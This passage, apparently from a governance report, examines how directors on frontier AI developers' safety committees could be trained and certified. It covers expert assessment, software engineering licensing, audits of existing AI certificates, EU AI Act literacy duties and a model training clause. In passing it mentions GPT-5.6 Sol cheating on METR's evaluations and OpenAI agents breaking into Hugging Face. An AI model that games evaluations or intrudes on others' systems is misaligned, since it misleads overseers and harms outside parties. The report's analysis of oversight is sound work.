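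odds of *H* after both endorse it = odds before × P(A endorses | *H*) / P(A endorses | not *H*) × P(B endorses | A endorses, *H*) / P(B endorses | A endorses, not *H*)

If a director starts at even odds that a safeguard works, and A endorses 80% of safeguards that work and 40% of those that don't, A's endorsement doubles the odds and raises the probability to 67%. If B is equally accurate and checks the safeguard independently, B's endorsement raises it to 80%. But if B reads A's memo and agrees nine times in ten whether or not the safeguard works, B's agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 67%. METR's conclusions about Sol relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so agreement between METR and OpenAI should count for less than agreement between two teams with separate data.

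An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the difference may come from which drugs each group chose to study, but a director can at least ask who paid for a test. Track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can assess today, such as the predicted date of an eclipse.

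In his account of credentials, Goldman assumes that certifiers pass trainees who have mastered the methods and beliefs the certifiers consider fundamental. In a field with rival schools, a credential would then show agreement with whichever school wrote the exam. Goldman also mentions a critique of the mental health profession by Robyn Dawes, who found its members' expertise doubtful despite their many credentials.

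### Discussing a field without practising it

Goldman assumes that the layperson stays a layperson, but a director may have several years in the job and can aim higher. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans, distinguishes two kinds of expertise that help to define that aim. Contributory expertise is enough skill and unwritten know-how to take full part in an activity. The standard example, according to American Scientist (2008), is doing experiments in a specialised science. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss such work competently with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself. Collins spent years studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, and outsiders acquire interactional expertise in roughly this way.

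Collins and Evans also describe lower levels of knowledge. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their 2007 book, explains that popular understanding is adequate only for settled science, and that someone who knows a field from its published papers may miss what its members consider important. A director who relies on management's briefings probably has popular understanding. One who studies only system cards may remember the benchmark scores without knowing which benchmarks researchers have stopped trusting.

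Interactional expertise is probably the realistic target for a safety committee, at least in evaluations and safety arguments. A director with it can ask what judgement calls the testers made, follow the answer, and notice when someone has avoided the question. It is also easier to test than whether a candidate is right about the field's disputed questions. Goldman allows a weaker sense of "expert" for someone who knows the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it, even if that person's own view is wrong. Assessors from rival schools of thought could agree on whether a candidate knows these things.

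Interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently without practising it, comes from long conversation with practitioners, so a director who meets the safety staff four times a year is unlikely to acquire it. Collins and Evans warn in *Expertise revisited II* against letting people claim a say in technical disputes merely by invoking the concept. Candidates should have to demonstrate this expertise by talking with people who do the work, although fluent conversation does not guarantee good judgment.

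### The software engineering licence

American software engineers faced a similar choice in the 1990s. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license them, and its licensing board asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society for help with an exam. The two professional societies were already working together on a body of knowledge for the field. In May 1999 the ACM's governing council opposed licensing as "premature" and unlikely to make software more reliable, according to its statement in Communications of the ACM. In June 2000 the ACM left the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too closely tied to licensing.

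The Texas board told the ACM's advisers that it wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. *Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM, presented the council's argument that no test could do this because software had nothing like a building code to test against. Most of the advisers also feared that the ACM's involvement would mislead people into thinking that somebody knew how to make software safe.

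*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM, also describes practical problems found by a task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Every candidate would have had to pass a general engineering exam with questions on fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The examiners typically took three years to update an exam, and used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had brought legal challenges over subjective marking. Nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or the government and would have been exempt. The field also lacked an agreed and comprehensive body of knowledge for such software. Knight and Leveson thought voluntary certification would share most of these problems.

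The exemption is the least relevant of these to directors, because they are few and known by name, and their company can require all of them to hold a qualification. The slow updates are more worrying for AI than for software. METR evaluated Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI had released Sol's successor by early September. Multiple-choice questions could test whether a candidate knows a committee's powers, but they would be a poor test of whether the candidate can find the weakest step in a safety case.

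Some computing professionals thought the ACM was wrong. Dennis Frailey argued in *Licensing Software Engineers* (Communications of the ACM) that licensing forces a field to define and organise what it knows. He accepted that a licence guarantees nothing, but pointed out that a college degree doesn't either. He warned that if computing professionals refused to help, other people would write the rules for them. Thomas Moran, a reader who wrote to Communications of the ACM, argued that some people already knew how to write safe programs and that society could not wait indefinitely for more research.

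Frailey and Moran had a point, and waiting would have a downside in AI too, since companies will fill their safety committees whether or not a standard exists. But the ACM kept supporting work on a body of knowledge while it opposed the licence, so a field can try to organise its knowledge without a licence. A licence adds pressure to agree. When researchers still disagree about basic concepts, this pressure may produce a compromise that is out of date within a year and hard to change because people's jobs depend on it.

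Texas went ahead with licensing software engineers, but an early search of the board's records, reported in Communications of the ACM, found only 44. Until 2006 candidates could qualify on experience alone, and after that they had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. Engineering societies and the Texas board developed a dedicated software engineering exam with NCEES, the council that runs America's engineering exams. Ten state licensing boards had written in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*.

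The software engineering PE exam began in 2013 and attracted 81 candidates in its first five sittings, NCEES reported. Fifteen people took it for the first time in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and it dropped this one after April 2019. Tim Miller, NCEES's director of exam services, suggested that few software graduates were taking the general exam that comes first, and that it is hard to attract candidates when state boards don't regulate the profession.

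These figures provide little evidence about whether the exam measured competence. Even with good records of the candidates' later work, 81 people would be too few to reveal a weak link between scores and performance. The figures are better evidence that few people will sit an exam that nobody requires. Anyone who builds an exam for directors should first find a board or body of trustees that will require it.

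### A rule for choosing

A certifying body can make the choice separately for each competence by asking four questions in order and stopping at the first "no".

1. **Do qualified assessors from rival schools give the same answers the same marks?** Have them mark a set of answers without conferring. Two assessors who each pass 80% of answers at random will agree 68% of the time, so the real figure should be well above that. If it isn't, offer no credential. A course can still teach the topic as an open dispute.
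2. **Do people who are known to be good at the task outscore people who have only read about it?** If they don't, offer a certificate of completion that lists what the course covered.
3. **Can an independent body run the assessment, revise it as fast as the subject changes, and find appointers who will ask for it?** If it can't, stay with the certificate. If it can, offer a certification with an expiry date.
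4. **Do certified directors perform better, and could a regulator define and police the role?** Until there is good evidence that they do, certification is the limit. If the answer is yes, and mistakes would harm people who have no say in the appointment, a licence is justified.

Comparing a release plan with the company's written commitments could pass the first three questions fairly soon. Judging whether a model is aligned fails the first. Whether interpreting an evaluation passes depends on how the examiner words the task. Assessors may never agree on how METR should have scored Sol's cheating, but they could agree on whether a candidate noticed that the scoring rule changes the result. No competence can pass the fourth question yet, because frontier developers have too few directors for anyone to show that certified ones do better.

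## Checking what existing certificates and director courses test

Several organisations already sell AI certificates to directors, auditors and risk managers. A board that wants a qualified safety director will probably look at these before it pays anyone to write a new exam. Anyone can find out a good deal about what a course teaches by reading its published syllabus.

### Auditing a syllabus

An auditor should fix the list of topics before reading any syllabus, because it is easy to write a list that a favourite course happens to satisfy. These seven cover most of the technical knowledge behind the competences that a safety committee needs:

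- dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm
- deceptive or misaligned behaviour, such as cheating on a task or evading monitors
- loss of control
- misuse of models for biological or cyber attacks
- security of model weights
- safety cases
- automated AI research, in which models do the work of building better models

The auditor then reads each unit's title and description and codes the unit against each topic. "Named" means the text uses the topic's name or a clear synonym. "Possible" means the topic would fit under the title but the text doesn't mention it. Everything else is "absent". The "possible" code is for titles like "Responsible AI", which could cover almost anything.

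For the course as a whole, the auditor records the hours, the exam format, the number of attempts, the price and the renewal terms.

Exam weights are a better guide to emphasis than the number of items in a syllabus. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) awards a Risk and AI (RAI) certificate. *2026 年 RAI の学習ガイドと学習目標*, the Japanese edition of its study guide, lists 107 learning objectives. About two-thirds of these (72) cover tools and methods, such as K-means clustering, a way of sorting data into groups. However, GARP gives tools and methods only 25 to 35% of the exam marks.

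### The NACD and Carnegie Mellon certificate

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, runs an online course with Carnegie Mellon University. NACD's *Effective AI Oversight for Directors Certificate Program* describes ten modules with 22 hours of material, which directors have up to six months to finish before taking a final exam. The fee, which includes two attempts at the exam, is $3,995 for corporate members, $4,495 for individual members and $4,995 for everyone else.

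None of the ten titles or descriptions names any of the seven topics. The table therefore shows only the "possible" codes.

| Module | Topics that would fit under it |
|---|---|
| 1. Program Overview | None |
| 2. Enterprise Data Management Fundamentals for AI Enablement | None |
| 3. Aligning Data and AI Strategy in Digital Transformation | None |
| 4. Data-Driven Decision Making | None |
| 5. Demystifying AI | Misaligned behaviour |
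| 6. Overview of Data and AI Infrastructure for Stakeholders | None |
| 7. Role of the Data and AI Leader | None |
| 8. Responsible AI Governance | Loss of control |
| 9. Securing AI: Ensuring Resilience, Reliability, and Trustworthiness | Evaluations, misuse, security of weights, safety cases |
| 10. Putting the Pieces Together | None |

On this generous reading, three modules might touch on every topic except automated AI research. At the average length of 2.2 hours each, they would take 6.6 hours, but they also have to cover how AI works and how to oversee fairness and transparency. The course therefore probably spends somewhere between no time and a few hours on the seven topics.

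A second person should code the modules separately, since some of these judgements are debatable. For example, module 6 covers infrastructure, and a developer keeps its weights on infrastructure, so another coder might mark weight security as possible there. With ten modules and seven topics there are 70 codes to compare. Suppose each coder marks six as possible and they have four of those in common. They then agree on 66 of the 70, or 94%, which sounds excellent. But two coders who placed their six marks at random would agree on about 84%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

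kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the coders' agreement score is about 0.64, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is decent, but the coders should still discuss the four codes they disagree on.

Five of the ten titles contain the word "data", which is good evidence that the course emphasises data. NACD says the course draws on Carnegie Mellon's programme for chief data and AI officers. A director who finishes it should be able to ask sensible questions about where a company's data comes from and who is responsible for it.

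A reader can't tell from the titles how hard the exam is or what an instructor covers in module 9, which might include an hour on the Hugging Face breach. According to NACD, passing demonstrates "competency mastery of AI oversight", but its course description gives no pass mark, number of questions or renewal date. A board considering relying on the certificate should ask for those, along with the module outlines and a few sample questions. It could also ask for more coverage of frontier risks. Carnegie Mellon has expertise in the subject, since it employs Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee.

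The second attempt helps competent candidates who had a bad day, but it makes the certificate less informative. If a candidate has probability *p* of passing one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)². A strong candidate's chance rises from 80% with one attempt to 96% with two, and a weak candidate's rises from 20% to 36%. The strong candidate is therefore four times as likely as the weak one to pass with one attempt, but only 2.7 times as likely with two. An appointing board can recover some of the lost information by asking candidates how many attempts they needed.

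### Other credentials

The AIGP is an AI governance certification from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to the IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, the exam has 100 questions and lasts three hours, including an optional break. The IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study. The fees and renewal terms below come from a commercial guide, Open Exam Prep's *The AIGP Is the First Real AI Governance Credential*, so they are worth confirming with the IAPP before buying.

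ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, offers one credential in AI audit (AAIA) and another in AI security management (AAISM). ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* and *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* set out the syllabuses. The fees come from Training Camp's *What Is AAIA?* and Open Exam Prep's *100+ Free AAISM Practice Questions*, and also need checking because training companies don't all quote the same figures. Holders renew the audit credential through continuing education rather than by resitting the exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*. The security credential also runs for three years, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*.

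GARP's *RAI Fees and Payments* lists the prices for the Risk and AI exam, and its *RAI FAQs* describes the format. Two of the other courses are for boards. INSEAD, the French business school, runs a four-day programme, *Steering board governance in an AI-driven world*, and NACD runs a two-hour workshop, *AI Strategy and Governance*. The last course in the table, MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), is about catastrophic risk. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs better-known courses of the same type.

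| Course or credential | Assessment | Time | Price | Renewal | Topics named, of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACD and Carnegie Mellon certificate | Final exam, two attempts | 22 hours | $3,995–$4,995 | — | None |
| IAPP's AIGP | 100 questions, about 30% on case studies | At least 30 hours of study | $649–$799 | Every two years, with 20 credits | None in its domain titles |
| ISACA's AAIA | 90 questions | 2.5-hour exam | $459–$599 | Every three years, with 30 credits | None |
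| ISACA's AAISM | 90 questions | 2.5-hour exam | $459 for members, plus $50 to apply | Every three years | None |
| GARP's RAI | 80 multiple-choice questions | 100–130 hours of study | $400–$750 | Voluntary | None in its objectives |
| INSEAD's AI for Boards | No exam listed | Four days | 11,600, probably in euros | — | None |
| NACD's board workshop | No exam listed | Two hours | — | — | None |
| MIT AI Alignment's course | Weekly discussion | Eight weeks | — | — | Misaligned behaviour |

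A dash marks something an auditor would have to ask the provider.

Price is a poor guide to rigour. GARP charges at most $750 for an exam that takes most people over 100 hours to prepare for, while INSEAD charges 11,600 for four days with no listed exam. INSEAD's fee looks normal for director education. Cooley's *2026 Director Education Opportunities* (2026) lists a four-day Harvard Business School course on becoming a corporate director at $12,500 to $13,000.

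ISACA's credentials come closest to covering the problems a frontier developer faces daily. The largest part of the audit exam, at 46%, includes testing techniques, threats specific to AI, and incident response. Technologies and controls, such as security architecture and monitoring, make up 38% of the security exam. Someone who has passed it is more likely than most directors to ask who can copy a model's weights, although weights do not appear in the syllabus.

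Few directors could get either credential, though. The security credential requires an existing qualification in information security, according to Open Exam Prep, and ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* describes the audit credential as being for people who already hold one in auditing. ISACA also offers a third credential, in AI risk, which requires experience in IT risk or advisory work and one of 25 earlier certifications, according to its *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*. A board would do better to look for these credentials in the internal team and the outside auditor that the White House Accord requires.

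GARP's syllabus mentions existential risk in the description of its module on risks, but not in any of the module's ten learning objectives, though one objective, on global challenges and risks, could cover it. A candidate with 100 hours to prepare for the exam would reasonably focus on the topics that the objectives spell out, and four of the objectives concern fairness and bias. The syllabus in *Attaining the AI Risk Management Certificate*, from the risk managers' association PRMIA, is a little more direct and lists misuse and cyber threats alongside bias and regulation. PRMIA's exam is entirely multiple choice.

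GARP is unusually careful about how holders describe its RAI certificate. They may not call themselves "RAI-certified", because GARP's only certification is the one for financial risk managers. The certificate requires no work experience, and GARP encourages about ten hours of training a year but doesn't require it. Listing the RAI therefore shows only that a director once passed a fairly demanding knowledge test, so a board should ask when the director passed it.

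NACD's workshop, at the other extreme, lasts two hours, and the certificate goes to the whole board in the organisation's name. NACD suggests that companies cite it in proxy statements, the documents they send to shareholders before a vote. It also says that the workshop affirms collective, not individual, readiness and should add to directors' own learning. That may suit a board that wants to agree on which committee handles AI. But the most useful information for a safety committee is whether any particular member can interpret an evaluation, and the certificate doesn't show this.

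INSEAD's course has an advantage over the exams because participants practise through role-play and simulations. They need at least a year of board experience to take part. Arguing with someone playing a chief executive is closer to a director's job than answering 80 multiple-choice questions, but INSEAD awards the certificate for completing the course, so it does not show how well a participant did. A shorter course from the Swiss business school IMD has similar aims. Gibson Dunn's *Director Education Opportunities* (2026) lists its topics as the effects of digital technology, its risks and ethics, and how to identify the right questions.

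MIT AI Alignment's reading group is nearly the opposite of all these. It covers threat models, evidence for misalignment, technical approaches to safety, and AI policy. One week covers specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal goal in a way its designers did not want. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests was an example, and a director who had taken the course would have known the term for it. But students do no work outside the weekly meetings. The course is also about AI systems rather than boards, so graduates would still have to learn what a safety committee can require and when.

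Exams also go out of date. According to Open Exam Prep, the current AIGP body of knowledge was approved on 9 September 2025 and took effect nearly five months later, on 2 February 2026. GARP revises its curriculum once a year. Either exam could stay current on principles, such as asking how testers scored a result, but not on the latest models.

### Competence standards for auditors

Competence requirements are further developed for auditors than for directors. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures with which an organisation manages its AI. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the bodies that audit and certify those systems. Erika Legara, a data scientist who sits on corporate boards and holds the AIGP, explains in *What boards should demand from AI* that this second standard came out in July 2025 and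 sets out the competence and rigour these bodies need.

The standard only helps a safety committee judge whether the firm that certified the company's management system was fit to do so. Even if it was, the models may be unsafe. If a company's written procedure requires monitoring only for its riskiest test runs, an auditor could correctly find that staff follow it every time, even while agents in an unmonitored run break into another company's systems. The flaw would be in the procedure, and spotting it takes knowledge of what agents can do.

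Legara also warns that auditors' skills in machine learning, data governance and model transparency still vary across the profession. A committee hiring the Accord's outside auditor should therefore ask who will do the work and which evaluations they have run or reviewed, even if the firm meets ISO/IEC 42006.

### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

These courses leave out frontier risks, and their providers can reasonably defend this because most companies use AI and don't build frontier models. Friso van der Oord, NACD's head of content, said the Carnegie Mellon course gives directors the tools to "oversee AI adoption". A hospital that rents a model from a developer has no frontier weights to guard and no training run to pause. Its directors need to know whether the model gets doses wrong, whether patients' data is safe, and who can switch the model off.

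Sims, in *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk certification for practitioners*, reports that 59% of professionals in fields such as IT audit and security did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, according to a 2026 ISACA poll. ISACA sells training on the subject, so it has an interest in the result, but the question is basic and the share is large. For companies that don't know this, an hour on data management or incident response is more useful than an hour on whether models can automate AI research.

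The argument doesn't apply to the boards of frontier developers. They also face the risk of failures in deployment, and the NACD certificate is some evidence that a director has studied how to oversee that risk. It is a reasonable first course for a director who knows nothing about AI. But a board shouldn't cite it to show that its safety committee can judge a safety case or a dangerous-capability evaluation, since nothing in the syllabus indicates that the course teaches or tests those skills.

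A director could fill some of the gaps by taking NACD's course for general oversight and one like MIT AI Alignment's for misalignment, then studying the company's own safety framework, which neither course covers. That director would be better prepared than most, but the board would still have no evidence that the director can find a flaw that would change a decision. Of the three, only NACD's course has an exam, and the exam's published topics don't include the documents in which such flaws appear.

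The NACD and INSEAD course descriptions also give no figures on what directors do differently afterwards. Completion rates and satisfaction surveys wouldn't show whether a course changed what directors do. Comparing graduates with other directors wouldn't show this either, since people who choose to spend 22 hours on AI were probably already more interested in it.

NACD could test its course fairly by taking 128 applicants, picking half at random to start immediately, and asking the rest to wait six months. It has more than 24,000 members to recruit from, compared with the few dozen directors on frontier safety committees. Before the second group starts, both groups would read the same evaluation report with a hidden flaw and write down what they would ask management. With 64 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation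 between the groups' average marks. This would show what directors learned, but not whether they behave differently in a real meeting. Researchers would need board minutes from before and after the course to find that out, and companies rarely let outsiders read those.

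## Using the legal duties on AI literacy and board training as a minimum

Directors take courses like NACD's by choice, but some laws require companies to teach people about AI, and others require directors to learn about cybersecurity. Laws like these could set a minimum for every director of a frontier AI developer. Depending on its wording, such a law might require directors to understand the material or only to attend the training.

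The best-known duty is in the EU's AI Act. Article 3 defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition covers companies that supply AI (providers), organisations that use it in their work (deployers) and people affected by AI.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025. Its first version, quoted in Burges Salmon's *AI literacy European Commission publishes FAQ*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level ..." among their staff and anyone else who operated or used AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors. The Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so American developers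 that sold AI there also had this duty.

The level of literacy required depended on what people already knew, where they would use the system and whom it would affect. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on Article 4, gives examples. Employees who use ChatGPT to translate text should know about risks such as hallucination, in which a model generates false information. People who work with high-risk systems may need more. Someone with a degree or experience in AI development would normally count as literate, though the company should still check that they know the risks of its own systems.

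### What the 2026 amendment changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed moving responsibility for AI literacy from companies to itself and the member states. Parliament and the Council, which had to agree on the text, left companies with a weaker duty, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, contains the final wording of the AI literacy duty and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. They must still consider people's knowledge and the context, but under a new sentence they need not guarantee that any particular person reaches a set level of literacy. The Commission and the member states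 must help them comply, and the Commission must also publish practical examples. The European AI Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

Suppose a company runs a one-hour course on its chatbot, and afterwards half the staff still can't tell when to check the chatbot's answers. Under the old wording, a regulator could have argued that the company had not done its best to reach a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now the company can reply that it ran a suitable course and that the law doesn't require a result. The practical difference may be small, because the Commission's guidance never required companies to measure what their employees knew, so a regulator would have struggled to prove that the level was insufficient.

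The lawmakers made the change mainly because strict obligations would not suit every kind of company and added a burden, particularly for smaller ones. Neither reason justifies weaker requirements for the board of a frontier developer, which has perhaps a dozen directors to train and plenty of money to do it.

### Certificates, records and enforcement

A company doesn't need a certificate to show compliance and can instead keep an internal record of its training and other guidance, according to the Commission's answers, which Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, also publishes in *Article 4*. OKdiario's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea sobre alfabetización* reports that this is still the position after the amendment and that there is no compulsory standard course. The Commission has collected more than 40 examples of AI literacy programmes, but according to its *AI talent, skills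 and literacy*, replicating them creates no presumption of compliance.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce Article 4 from August 2026, according to the Commission's answers. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching the article, though member states may add one, according to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025). The Commission expects any penalty to be proportionate, and thinks a penalty is more likely if there is proof that poor training led to an incident.

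Frontier developers may answer to a different regulator. The Commission's AI Office oversees AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's models, so the AI Office would presumably check OpenAI's compliance with Article 4 for that product. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. In some of them, it asked model developers about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring, but Mondaq does not list AI literacy among the subjects.

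### Whether directors are covered

Article 4 may not apply to most directors. In its answers, the Commission says the article covers anyone in the organisation "directly dealing with an AI system", and doesn't mention boards. A chief executive who sits on the board is clearly on the staff. An independent director isn't, so the article covers them only if they deal with the operation and use of an AI system on the company's behalf.

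The AI Act's literacy duty probably covers a director who uses a chatbot to summarise board papers, and the company should then teach them that the summary may be wrong. It may not extend to a director who votes on whether to release the chatbot, and nothing in the Commission's guidance supports extending it that far. One could argue for doing so because the Act defines literacy partly as the ability to deploy AI systems in an informed way, and a release is a major deployment decision, but this argument would be a weak basis for a qualification.

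Article 26(2) of the Act is stricter because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to competent, trained people. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the amendment left this requirement in place. However, those people oversee a system in use, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, not the company that built it. The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

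The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers company leadership. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities must get appropriate staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. A safety committee could use this to demand an outside expert. As the Commission summarises it, though, the commitment doesn't specify what these people must already know.

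### Three rules written for boards

Cybersecurity law explicitly covers directors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The NIS2 Directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, and takes effect through each member state's law. New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, applies to financial firms that the state licenses. Most frontier AI developers fall outside DORA and the New York rules, though some of their businesses may come under NIS2. All three are therefore more useful here as examples to follow than as binding law.

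| | DORA, Article 5(4) | NIS2, Article 20(2) | New York, section 500.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know | Each member of the management body | Each member of the management body | The board as a whole |
| What they must know | Enough to understand and assess technology risk and its effect on the firm's operations | Enough to identify risks and assess cybersecurity practices and their effect on the organisation's services | Enough to oversee cybersecurity risk, with advisers if needed |
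| Is training compulsory? | Yes, regularly, in proportion to the risk | Yes; national law fills in the details | Not under this section |
| How compliance is shown | No set form; supervisors can demand documents and inspect | National law decides; supervisors can ask for evidence | A yearly filing on compliance with the whole regulation, backed by records kept for five years |
| What happens on breach | Penalties under national law, which can reach individual directors | Penalties under national law | Enforcement against the firm by the state's financial regulator |

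All three ask for "sufficient" knowledge or understanding, and none of them defines it or requires an exam. DORA and NIS2 make up for this partly by requiring training, which is easier to check. New York lets a board rely on advisers, so a board that knows little could argue that it complies because it has hired someone who knows a lot. (Financial supervisors in many countries also assess bank directors individually for fitness, which is a separate check.)

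Under NIS2, each member state sets its own penalty for missed training. The directive's best-known fines, for which the maximum must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important organisations, apply instead to failures to manage cybersecurity risk or report incidents. But directors can also be held liable when their organisation fails to manage its cybersecurity risk, which gives them a reason to learn from the training.

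New York's yearly filing may be the most useful feature of the three, because two named people have something to lose if they sign it without checking. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must both sign, either to certify that the firm materially complied during the previous year or to acknowledge that it didn't and identify where it fell short.

The rules also differ on whether every director has to know something or only the board as a whole. Suppose a committee of five has one specialist, who has a 70% chance of spotting a flaw in an evaluation report, and four members who have no chance, so the committee spots the flaw 70% of the time. If all five instead had a 30% chance each and worked independently, at least one of them would spot it 83% of the time. The advantage shrinks if all five learned from the same briefing and so tend to miss the same things.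 Even then, a duty on each member makes it harder for four of them to leave everything to the fifth.

### A model clause

The following minimum duty for directors of a frontier AI developer combines the strongest parts of these texts.

> Each director must have, and keep up to date, enough knowledge and skill to identify the severe risks of the company's AI models, to assess its evaluations, safeguards and security, and to understand how their failure would affect people outside the company. Each director must complete training before first voting on a model's release and at least once a year afterwards. The training must suit the director's role and existing knowledge, and the models the company is training or selling at the time. Directors may use advisers but must know enough to question them. The company must give directors the time, information and independent help they need, and must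 keep records for five years of what each course covered, how long it lasted and who taught it. Every year the chief executive and the chair of the safety committee must sign and file a statement confirming that every director has met this duty, or naming those who have not and explaining why. The regulator may respond to a breach by fining the company or the director, publishing its finding, or suspending a director who remains untrained after a written warning.

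The duty on each director and the link between training and risk come from DORA. The aim of assessing the company's practices comes from NIS2, the filing and the five-year records come from New York, and the attention to existing knowledge comes from Article 4. The right to resources follows the EU's code of practice. Suspension extends a NIS2 power that lets authorities seek a temporary ban on chief executives whose organisations ignore earlier orders. The deadline before the first vote and the yearly minimum are added because "regularly" could otherwise mean every five years.

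### What the clause would catch

A director who joined a safety committee in January and voted on a release in February without any training would plainly be in breach. This could realistically happen under the White House Accord, because the companies aim to have their new committees meet by 31 January 2027.

The clause would also reveal training that is too general or out of date. If a company sent its directors only to a two-hour workshop on AI strategy, its records would list no training on evaluations or the security of model weights. If the directors last trained in early 2026, the records would show that they did so before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before any OpenAI model reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. A regulator could object in either case without judging how much any director knew.

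Since the records name the teacher, a regulator could also identify a board that had learned everything from the managers it oversees. The clause doesn't forbid this, but it entitles directors to independent help, and the regulator could ask why they never used it.

### What it would miss

A director might take a good course every year and learn what METR's time horizon is and why a confidence interval is important. If a slide in June gives GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon as 11.3 hours, the director might remember the definition and accept the figure without asking how METR treated the cheating attempts. The committee would then never learn how much the result depends on the scoring rule.

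This director may be in breach, because the clause requires the skill to assess an evaluation as well as the training. But the regulator has only the training records, which are in order, and the chief executive and the committee's chair would sign the yearly statement in good faith. Someone would have to test the director on a disputed evaluation to discover the problem, and none of these laws requires such a test.

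The clause could also penalise directors who are already experts. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, would be in breach if he missed his yearly session, even though he probably knows the material well enough to teach it. The Commission's approach to people with AI degrees suggests letting experienced directors skip what they already know and study only the company's own systems and rules. But if the exemption depends on a job title or a degree, it will excuse some people who have never read a safety case.

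It can't cover courage either. A director might find the flaw, understand what it means, and still vote for the release because the chief executive wants it.

The duty is still worth having, because it costs a frontier developer very little and would keep completely unprepared people from voting on a release. But once every director has to be trained, a training record can't help anyone choose between two of them. A company's yearly filing also wouldn't prove that its safety committee is competent.

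American developers also have no federal regulator to file the yearly statement with, since the Accord creates no regulatory requirements. A company could still put the clause in its bylaws and send the statement to its outside auditor or, at Anthropic, to the trustees who appoint most of the board. There would then be no fines, and whoever appoints the directors would have to decide how to deal with a director who never attended training.

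## Writing a syllabus and exam when experts disagree

Testing directors would reveal weaknesses that a training record can't, but an exam needs right answers, and experts don't agree on how large the worst risks are. In one study, a group of worried specialists put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100 at 20%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. If an examiner treats either figure as correct, some candidates will fail because of their opinions.

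### How far apart the experts are

Experts disagree about when AI will match people at most work. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

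According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, a condition that a manager might drop by shortening the expert forecast to "experts expect AGI by 2050". Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, half of 80%.

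In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by Cybernews, an online publication, 22.3% said AGI already exists and 52.4% said it still needs a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews used an easier definition, which requires a system to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The sample was small, but different definitions clearly explain some of the gap between "already" and "2050".

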